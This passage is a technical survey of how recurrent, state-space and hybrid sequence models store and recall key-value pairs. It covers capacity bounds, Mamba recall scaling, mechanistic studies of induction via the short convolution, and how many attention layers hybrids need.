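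A counting argument gives a lower bound on the size of the state. Suppose a context contains 32 pairs, the values come from a set of 8,192 tokens, and any of the 32 keys may come up next. Even if the keys are the same in every context, the values can take 8,192³² = 2⁴¹⁶ different combinations. The state therefore needs at least 416 bits to distinguish them, for the same reason that Alice's message needs at least k bits in Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's bound.

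Thirteen 32-bit numbers can hold 416 bits, so this argument rules out only tiny states. But the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the state stays the same size. A transformer avoids this limit because it stores more keys and values as the text gets longer.

### A lower bound for copying

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a theorem about any model with a fixed-size state, including LSTMs, Mamba and linear attention. The model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, followed by a marker, and must then reproduce the string. Copying is a chain of induction steps in which each correct token becomes the cue for the next.

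Let |S| be the number of different states the model can be in. The theorem gives

error rate > 1 − |S| / D^L

After the marker, everything the model writes depends only on its state, so it can produce at most |S| different outputs. Each output is correct for only one of the D^L equally likely strings, so a model with fewer than L·log₂D − 1 bits of state fails more than half the time. Adding parameters or computation does not help, because the theorem allows any update rule.

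By contrast, Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer whose width grows only logarithmically with the length of the random strings it copies. Its heads find an earlier occurrence of the last n tokens and copy the token that followed, much like an induction head that matches several tokens instead of one.

Real models can easily satisfy this bound. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits. A state of 1,000 such numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet when Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 tokens, the transformers needed about one-hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model.

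LSTMs did worse still. The largest one the researchers managed to train, with about 40 million parameters, did not learn to copy strings of 300 tokens even when they scored each character separately. In a further test, every model, including the LSTM, learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. On longer strings, the accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. These strings were well within the theoretical capacity of the states, so a large enough state does not guarantee that a model will learn to use it.

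### How recall scales in Mamba

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues estimated how many pairs a Mamba layer can recall in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (September 2026). They simplified the layer by removing its gates, decay and nonlinear functions, which leaves a short convolution followed by the outer-product memory above. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the memory is V by V, every token can have its own direction, and recall is perfect. Real layers are much smaller, so they compress each value into D numbers and each key into N numbers.

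The effect of this compression on recall can be worked out roughly as follows, for a context with N_f pairs and one query:

1. The pair whose key matches the query adds 1 to the score of the correct token.
2. Every other pair adds a small error to the score of each token. The error is the product of an overlap between keys, about 1/√N, and an overlap between values, about 1/√D.
3. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their total has a typical size of √(N_f/(ND)). The correct value also overlaps with other tokens by about 1/√D. Together, the two sources give an error of typical size σ = √((N_f + N)/(ND)).
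4. The largest of V random errors of size σ is about σ√(2 ln V). The layer answers correctly if the score of the correct token, 1 plus its own error, is larger than that.

This gives the formula of Koren and colleagues,

P(correct) ≈ Φ(√(ND/(a·N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for the multi-query task, where the later tokens add errors of their own.

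For 32 pairs, a vocabulary of 8,192 and N = 16, the formula gives 95% accuracy when D is 104. The table shows what it predicts if the same memory holds other numbers of pairs.

| Pairs in the context | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% |
| 32 | 95% |
| 64 | 62% |
| 128 | 20% |

This outer-product memory stores pairs in 16 × 104 = 1,664 numbers, far more than the 13 numbers of 32 bits that the counting argument requires. Its size still grows at the best possible rate, because ND has to grow in proportion to N_f·log V, and Koren and colleagues prove that the state of any recurrent model with fixed precision must grow at that rate.

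The researchers trained simplified and full one-layer Mamba models with many combinations of N and D. The simplified models' accuracies were close to the predicted curve. The full models followed a curve of the same shape after the researchers halved the parameter a to fit the data. They reported the best of several training runs for each combination, so the results measure what a layer can store but not how reliably training achieves it. At larger scales, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000, accuracy fell somewhat faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts.

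Adding layers has the same effect as enlarging N. In one setting, models with one layer and N = 12, two layers and N = 6, three layers and N = 4, and four layers and N = 3 all recalled about 38% of the values. When the researchers translated a trained model's state back into vocabulary terms, they found a table with high entries at the pairs in the context, which supports the claim that trained models store outer products.

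There is less evidence from language models. Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models lists of random eight-letter keys and five-digit values. In every model, from 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model was the most accurate, but the smaller ones did not rank in order of size.

### Induction as a design test

Before Mamba, developers used small recall tasks to find out why state-space models lagged behind transformers on language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such abilities account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a marker appears among random letters and again at the end, and the model must return the letter that first followed it. The associative recall task requires the model to remember several pairs. The table gives the accuracy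 of two-layer models.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space designs. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked a way to store a token that follows a particular event and a way to compare tokens at different positions. They designed the H3 layer to provide both. With queries Q, keys K and values V, its output is

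Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The shift component brings the previous token's key forward, which is the association step. To store the pair (a, 3), the layer multiplies this key by the current value, so that 3 passes through only if the token before it was `a`. The diagonal component then keeps 3 in its state for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying by Q outputs it when the current token is `a` again. One layer can therefore perform both steps of induction.

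H3 also improved on earlier state space models on ordinary text. In 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 21.0 on web text, compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. H3 differs from the earlier layers in more than its ability to recall, so this doesn't prove that induction caused the improvement.

### Mamba's million-token test

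Gu and Dao used a similar induction task with longer sequences. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on sequences of 64 to 1,048,576 tokens. The table shows accuracy at some of these lengths.

| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, RoPE | 100% | 83.6% | 31.3% | 5.5% | out of memory |
| Attention, xPos | 100% | 99.6% | 67.6% | 7.8% | out of memory |
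| H3 | 100% | 80.9% | 39.5% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Mamba | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

xPos is a variant of RoPE for longer sequences. Guessing would score about 6%. Mamba had 74,000 parameters, about half as many as the attention models, and was the only model that kept working far beyond the training length. The attention models had the whole context available, so they failed because they did not generalise to unseen lengths, not because they lacked memory.

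Mamba's result is consistent with the capacity limits, which depend on how much the model has to store, not on how long it has to store it. Gu and Dao attribute the result to Mamba's ability to store the relevant token and ignore everything in between. One token from a vocabulary of 16 takes four bits, whether the sequence has 256 tokens or a million. Copying a random sequence of a million such tokens would require storing four million bits.

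The hard part of this test is avoiding gradual loss. In the simple gated update, a gate of 0.00001 at every irrelevant token would leave only 0.005% of the stored value after a million tokens, while a gate of 0.0000001 would leave 90%. Because its gate depends on the token, a selective model can preserve the value this well and still forget other tokens that pass through the same channel, which a model with a fixed decay cannot do.

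Training does not always produce such a gate. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, gave small models four pairs, then distractor tokens in the same format, then one query. Versions of Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and another recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, all scored about 2%, which is chance, even on sequences of only 64 tokens. An attention model scored 100%. Limited capacity does not explain the failure, since the same kind of Gated DeltaNet layer could recall 32 pairs almost perfectly without distractors.

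The researchers then varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, which raised the number of successful Gated DeltaNet runs to 7 in 10, from 1 in 10 with a fixed distance and more queries per sequence. These models read the sequence in both directions, but a version that read only forwards, as a language model does, succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. The preprint has not passed peer review and its models are tiny, but it shows that a recurrent model can fail at recall because it has not learned what to ignore.

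### Overwriting and forgetting

Plain linear attention only adds to its state, so interference accumulates. Newer designs change the update so that it also removes old content. The table gives the updates as *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) describes them. S is the state before the current token.

| Design | New state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + k·vᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | α·S + k·vᵀ |
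| DeltaNet | S + β·k·(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α·S + β·k·(v − α·Sᵀk)ᵀ |

The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. Mamba-2 multiplies the whole state by α before each write. DeltaNet reads Sᵀk, the value already stored under the key, and writes only the difference between it and the new value. If the key has length one and β is 1, this replaces the old value, so after `A 6` and later `A 8`, a query for A returns only the value for 8. Linear attention would return the sum of the values for 6 and 8.

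The correction also lets DeltaNet recall the most recent pair exactly when its key overlaps with earlier ones. Suppose k₁ and k₂ have length one and a dot product of 0.6. After storing v₁ under k₁ and then v₂ under k₂, linear attention answers a query for k₂ with v₂ + 0.6·v₁. DeltaNet subtracts the 0.6·v₁ as it writes, so it returns exactly v₂. But a query for k₁ now returns 0.64·v₁ + 0.6·v₂ instead of v₁ + 0.6·v₂, which makes v₁ harder to tell from v₂.

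Forgetting has a similar drawback. Gated DeltaNet's decay clears clutter in long contexts, but it applies to the whole state, so the design gives up some of DeltaNet's selectivity (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Once an update has removed something from the state, the model cannot get it back. In a short example from *Integral DeltaNet* (2026), both Mamba-2 and DeltaNet recover two later answers but lose the first.

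More recent designs control the removal more finely. Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own rate of decay. Gated DeltaNet-2 also uses separate gates to erase old content and write new content, while earlier versions control both with a single β. *Mamba-3* (2026) instead uses complex-valued state transitions and has a version that processes several inputs and outputs at once. It still adds pairs to a decaying state without first reading what is there.

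Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA compared these designs in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens each. The recurrent models all had states of the same size, so differences between them come from how they use the state. The table shows each model's accuracy at finding one of several key-value facts hidden in filler text, and its average on six tasks that require finding information in real documents of up to 2,000 tokens.

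| Model | Facts, 1,000 tokens | Facts, 2,000 tokens | Facts, 4,000 tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 29.0% | 21.2% | 21.4% | 26.8% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 49.4% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 28.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 28.1% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 54.0% | 44.2% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 72.6% | 51.4% | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| Transformer | 75.6% | 66.6% | 38.2% | 38.1% |

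Designs that correct what they have stored do better on the hidden facts than those that only add to it and let it decay. Removing the correction from Gated DeltaNet-2, while keeping the state size and number of parameters the same, lowered its score from 37.8% to 30.9% at 4,000 tokens. However, the older Gated DeltaNet beat Gated DeltaNet-2 by 60.6% to 31.8% on one test with a single hidden fact. On real documents, the best recurrent model scored only three points above Mamba-2 and eight points below the transformer. All of these results come from the developers' tests of their own design.

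The figures don't include xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM that also has layers with a matrix memory. Koren and colleagues say they have not yet extended their theory to xLSTM, RWKV or DeltaNet.

Comparisons like these also depend on training and on parts of the layer other than the state update. Boesch and Wee tested several designs, each with a state of 1,024 numbers, on recalling 32 pairs. Gated DeltaNet without a short convolution recalled 52% of the values at the default learning rate and 87% at three times that rate. With the convolution, it recalled 98% at the default rate. The 32 values, drawn from 26 tokens, contain only about 150 bits of information, so even the weakest of these layers had far more state than the counting argument requires.

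## How Mamba performs induction inside one block

Two recurrent models with the same recall accuracy may produce their answers in different ways. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on associative recall, then changed their internal activations to find where each one combines a key with its value. Mamba, which recalled about 90% of the values, at first appeared to skip this association step, but the researchers later found it in the short convolution inside Mamba's block.

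### Corrupting and restoring the key

Their method is the interchange intervention, which overwrites one activation in a model with the activation from a different input. In the sequence `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`, the correct next token is 3. The test has three steps:

1. **Original run.** The model reads the sequence, and the researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They replace the earlier C with another key, such as G. The final C now has no match, so the probability of 3 falls.
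3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one activation with the saved one, then let the model compute the rest. If the probability of 3 recovers, that activation carried the missing information about the key.

In a two-layer model, the researchers restored the input to the second layer at one position at a time. Each position corresponds to a different route:

- **The value (3).** If restoring here brings the answer back, the first layer has already copied the identity of C to the token after it. A previous-token head does this, and Arora and colleagues take it as the sign of induction.
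- **The query (the final C).** If restoring here works, the first layer has already found the answer and written it at the last position. The researchers call this direct retrieval.
- **The key (the earlier C).** If restoring here works, the key's identity has not yet moved, so the second layer performs the whole task. This is also direct retrieval, one layer later.

### Seven designs on the same task

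The keys and values came from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. Each sequence contained 32 pairs, a divider and one query. The researchers trained two-layer models of five widths on 100,032 sequences, tried a range of learning rates for each, and kept the best. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each model gave to the correct value.

| Model | Width 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Position where restoring works |
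|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | Value |
| Based | 21.8 | 92.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 | Value |
| Mamba | 6.5 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 90.3 | Query (key at width 32) |
| DeltaNet | 1.1 | 66.7 | 85.3 | 55.5 | 84.8 | Query |
| Hyena | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.7 | 29.9 | Query |
| BaseConv | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 | Did not learn the task |
| H3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Did not learn the task |

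Hyena replaces attention with long learned convolutions and gates. BaseConv is a simpler gated convolution that multiplies a convolution of the input elementwise by a linear projection of the same input. H3's failure is surprising because it almost solved Fu and colleagues' recall test, although that test had far fewer possible answers.

The interventions clearly distinguished the successful models by where restoring the activation recovered performance. At width 256, corrupting the key lowered Based from 98.5% to 7.4%. Restoring the activation at the value brought it back to 98.5%, while restoring it at the query left it at 7.1%. Corrupting the key lowered Mamba from 90.3% to 4.9%. Restoring the activation at the value raised it only to 5.4%, while restoring it at the query brought it back to 90.3%.

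Based, a 2024 architecture, alternates short convolutions with linear attention. In the two-layer version, the first layer is a convolution over the current token and the two before it, and the second is linear attention. The convolution copies the key's identity to the value's position, and linear attention then stores the pair and looks it up. Based therefore splits induction across two layers as a transformer does, with a convolution in place of the previous-token head.

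If Mamba performs both steps in one layer, it should not need a second one. At width 256, one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version. One-layer attention failed, and so did one-layer Based, which has only the convolution. Three-layer Mamba usually did the recall in its first layer, sometimes in its last, and never in the middle one.

### What the short convolution contributes

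A Mamba block first projects each token's vector into a larger number of channels. A short convolution then mixes each channel with its values at the three preceding positions, and the selective state-space model processes the result. The step size, the key for writing to the state and the query for reading it all come from this mixed input, so each can depend on the current token and the three before it.

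Arora and colleagues tested Mamba with its convolution shortened from the default width of four to three, two and one, and with no convolution. With a width of one, each position sees only itself, and Mamba failed. Performance rose sharply at a width of two, which adds the previous token. Based also scored close to zero when its convolution was shorter than two tokens or absent, and it failed when they replaced the convolution with a very long one of the kind Hyena uses. The long filter covers the previous token, so it probably failed because training did not make it pick out that token sharply.

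Koren and colleagues found the same dependence in a simplified one-layer Mamba. With only a state-space model and a convolution of width two, the layer achieved nearly perfect recall. Without the convolution, it failed completely. They also worked out how a single layer can perform induction. On a sequence that contains A B and later A, their circuit works as follows:

1. The input projection makes two copies of every token's vector.
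2. The convolution shifts one copy forward by one position and leaves the other in place. At B, the layer therefore has both A and B.
3. The layer builds its key from the shifted copy and its value from both copies, and adds their outer product to the state. The state now links A to B.
4. At the second A, the layer builds its query from the unshifted copy, so A matches the stored key.
5. The output projection discards the shifted half of what the layer retrieves and keeps the half that holds B.

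To check whether training finds this solution, Koren and colleagues multiplied together the weight matrices of a trained linear model. Many different sets of weights can implement the same circuit, but these products are the same for all of them. In the trained model, the query depended almost entirely on the current token and the key on the token before the stored value, as expected for this circuit. They ran this check only on the simplified model.

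Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, help to explain why the convolution matters so much. They studied Mamba-style recurrences without the convolution, on the task in which the model must return the token that followed the first appearance of a trigger. Suppose the state is a single number h, and a token u changes it to

a(u)·h + b(u)

where a(u) lies between −1 and 1, and both a and b depend only on the current token. They prove that no such model can solve every case of the task even with three tokens in the vocabulary and sequences of length five. The token B has to replace the contents of the state when it comes right after the trigger, and leave them alone when it appears anywhere else. A gate that depends only on the current token has to treat both cases alike.

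A convolution lets the gate depend on the previous token as well. The gate can then open only when that token is the trigger, so a single stored number is enough to keep the right answer until the end. Zattra and colleagues left convolutions out because they can provide this context. They instead use a gate that depends on the stored state, and prove that a model of this kind that stores one number can solve the task for any vocabulary size and sequence length. The proof assumes exact real numbers and does not show that training would find the solution.

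The impossibility result applies to a state of one number. Other work shows that input-gated models can solve the task with more width and extra structure. A full Mamba layer has many channels, so its failure without a convolution in Arora and colleagues' experiments may reflect what training finds rather than a strict limit. Other recurrent designs depend less on the convolution. For example, Boesch and Wee's Gated DeltaNet models could still recall most pairs without one, though from a much smaller vocabulary.

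A short convolution is not enough, since Hyena has one and still recalled fewer than a third of the values. The layer also needs a way to compare the current token with stored keys.

The convolution also removes the need for a positional encoding. When Arora and colleagues removed the absolute position vectors from an attention model of width 256, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5.62%. The state-space models generally did better without such vectors.

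### The key moves to the token after the value

After the ablation, the researchers returned to Mamba with a more precise intervention. They corrupted the key as before but restored the short convolution's output inside each layer to see where the convolution carried the key's identity.

In a transformer, the key would move to the value. Only one of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree did this, in its second layer. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the token after the value. In `C 3 F 9`, for example, C and 3 come together at F, which is possible because the convolution's window there covers F, 3, C and the token before C.

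A convolution of width two cannot do the same, since at F it covers only F and 3. Mamba still learned the task at that width, so those models must have combined the key and the value at the value's position, as in the circuit of Koren and colleagues. The task therefore does not require the extra delay, though it seems Mamba tends to learn it when its window is wide enough.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) had already found the same delay in a 24-layer Mamba language model with 130 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They used path patching, which replaces an activation with one from a corrupted input and lets the change affect the output only along chosen routes. Their sequences had the form A B … A, and the corrupted versions replaced the first A or the B with a different token. They tested 128 random sequences per condition and measured the change in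 the logit of B.

First, they replaced the state just before the second A in one layer at a time. Layer 17 (counting from zero) had by far the largest effect, between −8.1 and −10.2 for distances of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. When B's logit falls by 9, its odds against any token with an unchanged logit fall by a factor of about 8,000. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, which shrank from −2.0 to −0.7 as the distance grew. The researchers describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, though layer 12 had an effect of about −2 at the two longest distances.

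They then traced how the information entered layer 17's state. The table gives the change in the logit of B at three distances.

| Activation replaced in layer 17 | Token changed | Distance 8 | Distance 32 | Distance 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the state at B | B | 0.0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Input to the state at the token after B | B | −9.69 | −16.84 | −9.13 |
| Input to the convolution at B | B | −9.11 | −13.95 | −9.50 |
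| Input to the convolution at the first A | A | −8.27 | −11.35 | −8.96 |
| Input to the convolution at B | A | −0.88 | 0.72 | −0.54 |

Replacing the state's input at B had no effect, while replacing it one token later removed most of the model's preference for B. So the convolution combines A and B at the token after B, and the state stores them there. This association happens mostly inside layer 17. Layers 0 to 16 also have convolutions and could have copied A into the vector at B, as a previous-token head does, but changing A had little effect through that vector (last row).

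Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" motif. They also saw it in a task with no repeated pattern of the form A B … A. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to", where it should predict "Brandon". The information about each name again entered the state one token after the name.

The motif has now appeared in toy models trained only on recall and in a language model trained on text, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of either setting. Neither group of researchers explains it. The delay probably hurts performance little, even when the pattern repeats immediately, as in A B A. In that case the token after B is the second A, and Mamba updates its state before reading from it, so it can store the pair and use it at the same position.

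The delay affects how to look for induction in Mamba. Researchers can rewrite a Mamba layer as a form of attention and inspect the implied weights. Since the layer stores the pair one token after B, much of the weight from the second A would probably fall on that later token. A prefix-matching score counts only the weight on B, so it could be low even for a layer that completes the pattern correctly.

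### A study of repeated sequences

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reach a somewhat different conclusion in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. The paper is mostly about a bottleneck at layer 20 of Mamba-130M and ways to relieve it, but a short appendix examines induction. They gave Mamba sequences with repeated parts and compared its recurrent states at matching positions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The states were very similar, which they interpret as recognition of the repeated pattern.

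They also say that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer before induction emerges, and that its induction grows stronger as the context repeats. They cite the growing size of the hidden state over the sequence as evidence.

This evidence is weaker than the patching results because neither measurement shows that the model retrieves B. Two positions that follow the same few tokens would have similar states in almost any recurrent model, whether or not it could predict the next token. A state that accumulates pairs also tends to grow over the sequence, even if nothing repeats.

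The patching experiments of Wang and colleagues also count against at least the strong form of the claim about longer contexts. In their sequences, A had appeared only once before, and replacing layer 17's state had about the same effect at a distance of 8 tokens (−9.65) as at 128 (−8.44), so one earlier copy was enough. Mamba may still complete patterns less reliably than a transformer in short contexts, but testing that would require running both models on the same repeated sequences and comparing the probabilities they assign to the correct tokens.

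### Whether Mamba "does induction"

Arora and colleagues reach two different conclusions about whether Mamba performs induction. After the experiments on the second layer's input, they conclude that most state-space models, including Mamba, do not solve recall by induction. After the experiments on the convolution, they write that "Mamba too performs induction". The conclusions differ because they use different definitions of induction.

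Three definitions are in use:

| Definition | One-layer transformer with smeared keys | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Two attention layers, one of which passes the previous token's identity to the other | No | No |
| An attention head that attends to the token after an earlier copy and copies it | Yes | No, since it has no attention heads |
| Any mechanism that first associates a token with the one before it, then retrieves it by matching | Yes | Yes |

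*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses the strictest definition, describing induction heads as composed of two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues define them by behaviour, and Arora and colleagues settle on a two-stage definition, which is the broadest.

Strictly speaking, Mamba performs induction without having induction heads, but the broadest definition is the most useful for comparing architectures. Wang and colleagues also treat Mamba and transformers as implementing the same algorithm, because both combine neighbouring tokens and store them in a form that a later token can look up, though they describe the comparison as qualitative.

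The two answers also differ because intervening on the second layer's input can detect an association only if one layer writes it and another reads it. If a single layer does both, the association never appears at the value's position between the layers. A two-layer transformer with smeared keys would give the same result if its first layer performed the whole induction, even though its heads would meet the behavioural definition. So the test identifies which layers take part in the mechanism, and direct retrieval can still include an association step.

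Arora and colleagues link Mamba's lower accuracy to direct retrieval, citing Jelassi and colleagues on the limits of state-space models. But those limits also apply to the linear attention in Based, which recalled the same 32 pairs almost perfectly. One-layer Mamba also beat two-layer Mamba at width 256, which suggests that part of the shortfall came from training.

### When the key and the value are not adjacent

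In standard associative recall, each value directly follows its key, but in language other words often come between them. The answer to "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" is "John", and the number of words between "John" and "chicken" could vary.

Arora and colleagues designed a task called Associative Treecall to test this case. A random grammar generates each sequence by repeatedly expanding symbols into short strings, which gives the sequence a tree structure. The last symbol in each expansion is the parent of the others. If one expansion produces `a b c`, then `c` is the parent of `a` and `b`, and a query for `a` should return `c`. In longer sequences, other expansions may come between a symbol and its parent, so no fixed shift can link them. The grammar had 20 possible output symbols and up to five symbols in each expansion.

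Mamba matched or outperformed every other design at every width, despite the variable distances. The intervention results were broadly the same as before. Restoring at the value recovered most of the performance of attention, Based and BaseConv, while the other designs relied on direct retrieval in either their first or second layer.

The grammar makes some query-answer pairs likelier than others, so a model can get part of the task right by memorising the likely ones. To test for this, the researchers kept 20% of the possible pairs out of the training data. The attention model with width 256 scored 95.62% on pairs seen in training but 68.12% on the held-out pairs. Mamba relied on memorisation more than the other designs, though it generalised better than most designs without attention.

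Without its convolution, Mamba failed at ordinary recall but still scored 93.4% on the tree task at width 256. This was lower than its score with the convolution but slightly higher than the scores of Based (92.2%) and BaseConv (89.7%).

The mechanism also changed in Mamba models with no convolution or a convolution of width one. Restoring the second layer's input at the value now recovered most of the lost performance. The first layer's state-space model had taken over the association step, and the second layer performed retrieval, as in a transformer.

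A state-space model can therefore do the work of a previous-token head, even over variable distances. It is unclear why training finds this solution on the tree task but not on ordinary recall. Vocabulary size may be part of the reason, because with 20 symbols instead of 8,192, the model sees each association far more often during training. The experiments used only small models trained on synthetic tasks, so they do not show whether a language model without convolutions would learn the same two-layer mechanism.

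## The fewest attention layers a hybrid needs in theory and in small models

In Arora and colleagues' tree task, a state-space layer could do the association step. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers, so they can use a recurrent layer to mark each token with the identity of the previous one and a single attention layer to do the retrieval.

### A recurrent layer followed by attention

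Even a very simple recurrent layer can mark a token with the one before it. Suppose its update is h_t = 0.1·h_{t−1} + 0.9·x_t and it reads X A B C A. At position 3, its state is 0.9B + 0.09A + 0.009X. The residual stream also contains B, so the next layer's key matrix can subtract the B part. This leaves 0.09A + 0.009X, which contains ten times as much of the previous token, A, as of X.

The table shows what happens when an attention layer builds its keys from these marks and its query from the current token. It covers the case where the token vectors are perpendicular and the head scales the marks so that 0.09A scores 10.

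| Position | Token | Mark | Score for the query A | Attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | none | 0 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | A | 0.09X | 0 | under 0.01% |
| 3 | B | 0.09A + 0.009X | 10 | 99.97% |
| 4 | C | 0.09B + 0.009A + … | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | A | 0.09C + 0.009B + … | 0.1 | under 0.01% |

The head attends to B and copies it, so the model performs induction with one attention layer. Short convolutions, like those in Mamba and Based, can make a cleaner mark.

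The attention layer in this circuit needs no positional encoding, because the marks already record which token came before which. A result from a much larger model fits this. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. When they adapted it to long texts, it scored 85.0 on a long-context benchmark at 64,000 tokens with its rotary encoding removed and 76.9 with the encoding rescaled. They suggest that the recurrent layers already supply positional information.

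One attention layer is also the minimum a fixed-size model needs to recall an unlimited number of pairs. Without attention, the model has only its recurrent states, so Jelassi and colleagues' limits on fixed-size states apply. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's bound on one-layer transformers does not apply to the hybrid, because the recurrent layer has already put the previous token into each key. A model can recall a small number of pairs without attention, as Arora and colleagues showed with a one-layer Mamba.

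### Attention followed by a recurrent layer

Reversing the order removes this advantage. An ordinary attention layer at the bottom of the model has no information about the previous token in its keys. On X A B C A, it can do one of two useful things:

- **Mark each token with the previous one.** This works if the layer has a suitable positional encoding, but it leaves the retrieval to the recurrent layer. That layer has to store the link from A to B in its state before the second A appears.
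- **Find the first A.** The head at position 5 can attend to position 2, but the vector there contains no information about B. If the head copies the position label instead, the recurrent layer learns that it needs the token at position 3, which it must already have stored.

In both cases, the model retrieves from a fixed-size state, so accuracy falls as the number of pairs grows. The attention layer's much larger memory doesn't help because the head cannot search it for the right information.

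The order matters less in a deep model that alternates attention and recurrent layers, because even if the model starts with attention, only its first attention layer lacks a recurrent layer below it.

### A task that is costly for both pure designs

Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, prove that some tasks take many resources for recurrent models and for transformers but few for a hybrid. In each task, the model must find a small piece of control information, which may lie far back in the context, and use it to look something up in a longer stretch of text.

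Their simplest example is selective copying. The sequence contains word tokens and number tokens, and the most recent number sets how far back the model should look. In `c a #3 d b e f`, the answer is the third token from the end, `b`.

A recurrent model has difficulty because a new number could arrive at the last moment. If the numbers run from 1 to N, the model has to keep the last N tokens in its states, which takes memory proportional to N·log M for a vocabulary of M tokens. Cooper and colleagues prove this by noting that the answers to all N possible questions together reveal all N tokens. With N = 1,000 and M = 50,000, their inequality requires about 13,100 bits for 87.5% accuracy, which would fit in 410 numbers of 32 bits. Like the copying bound, this rules out only small states, although the requirement keeps growing with N.

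The limit on transformers concerns sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If the layers have windows W₁ to W_k, the output depends on at most the last W₁ + … + W_k tokens, so the transformer will miss the number token if it is farther back than that. Full attention satisfies this bound automatically, so the theorem does not rule out ordinary transformers solving the task. It shows only that they need a working memory that grows with the length of the context.

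The hybrid solves selective copying with one Mamba layer and one attention layer:

1. The Mamba layer's step size is 1 at number tokens and 0 at all others. Its state therefore always contains the most recent number.
2. The layer writes this number into the residual stream at every position.
3. The attention layer uses the number as its query and each position's distance from the end as its key. It copies the word at the matching distance.

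The Mamba layer needs to store only one number, and the attention layer needs a window of only about N tokens. The construction works for every input, but it finds the word by distance, so it is not induction.

### The layer count for associative recall

Cooper and colleagues' second task is closer to induction. The query is a word written in binary, with its digits scattered through the text. If C has the code 10, the digits in `C A 1 D B 0` spell C, so the model must return A, the token that followed the last C.

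Their construction has three layers:

1. **A Mamba layer decodes the query.** At each binary digit, it shifts the digits in its state along by one place and adds the new one. Other tokens leave the state unchanged.
2. **An attention layer performs association.** One head copies the previous token into each position, while another preserves the current token.
3. **A second attention layer performs retrieval.** It matches the decoded word against the previous tokens and copies the token it finds. A positional term makes it choose the latest match.

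The two attention layers form the standard induction circuit, with a query from the recurrent layer. The construction proves that two attention layers are enough, but not that both are necessary. Cooper and colleagues use a simplified Mamba layer without the short convolution. A full Mamba layer could in principle decode the query in some channels and shift the previous token forward in others, so attention would only have to do the retrieval.

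Training did not find such a solution, although the construction shows that suitable weights exist. With a 32-word vocabulary, none of the trained two-layer models learned anything. Among three-layer models, the hybrid eventually exceeded 50% accuracy but was still far from solving the task, while no pure transformer or pure state-space model exceeded 40%.

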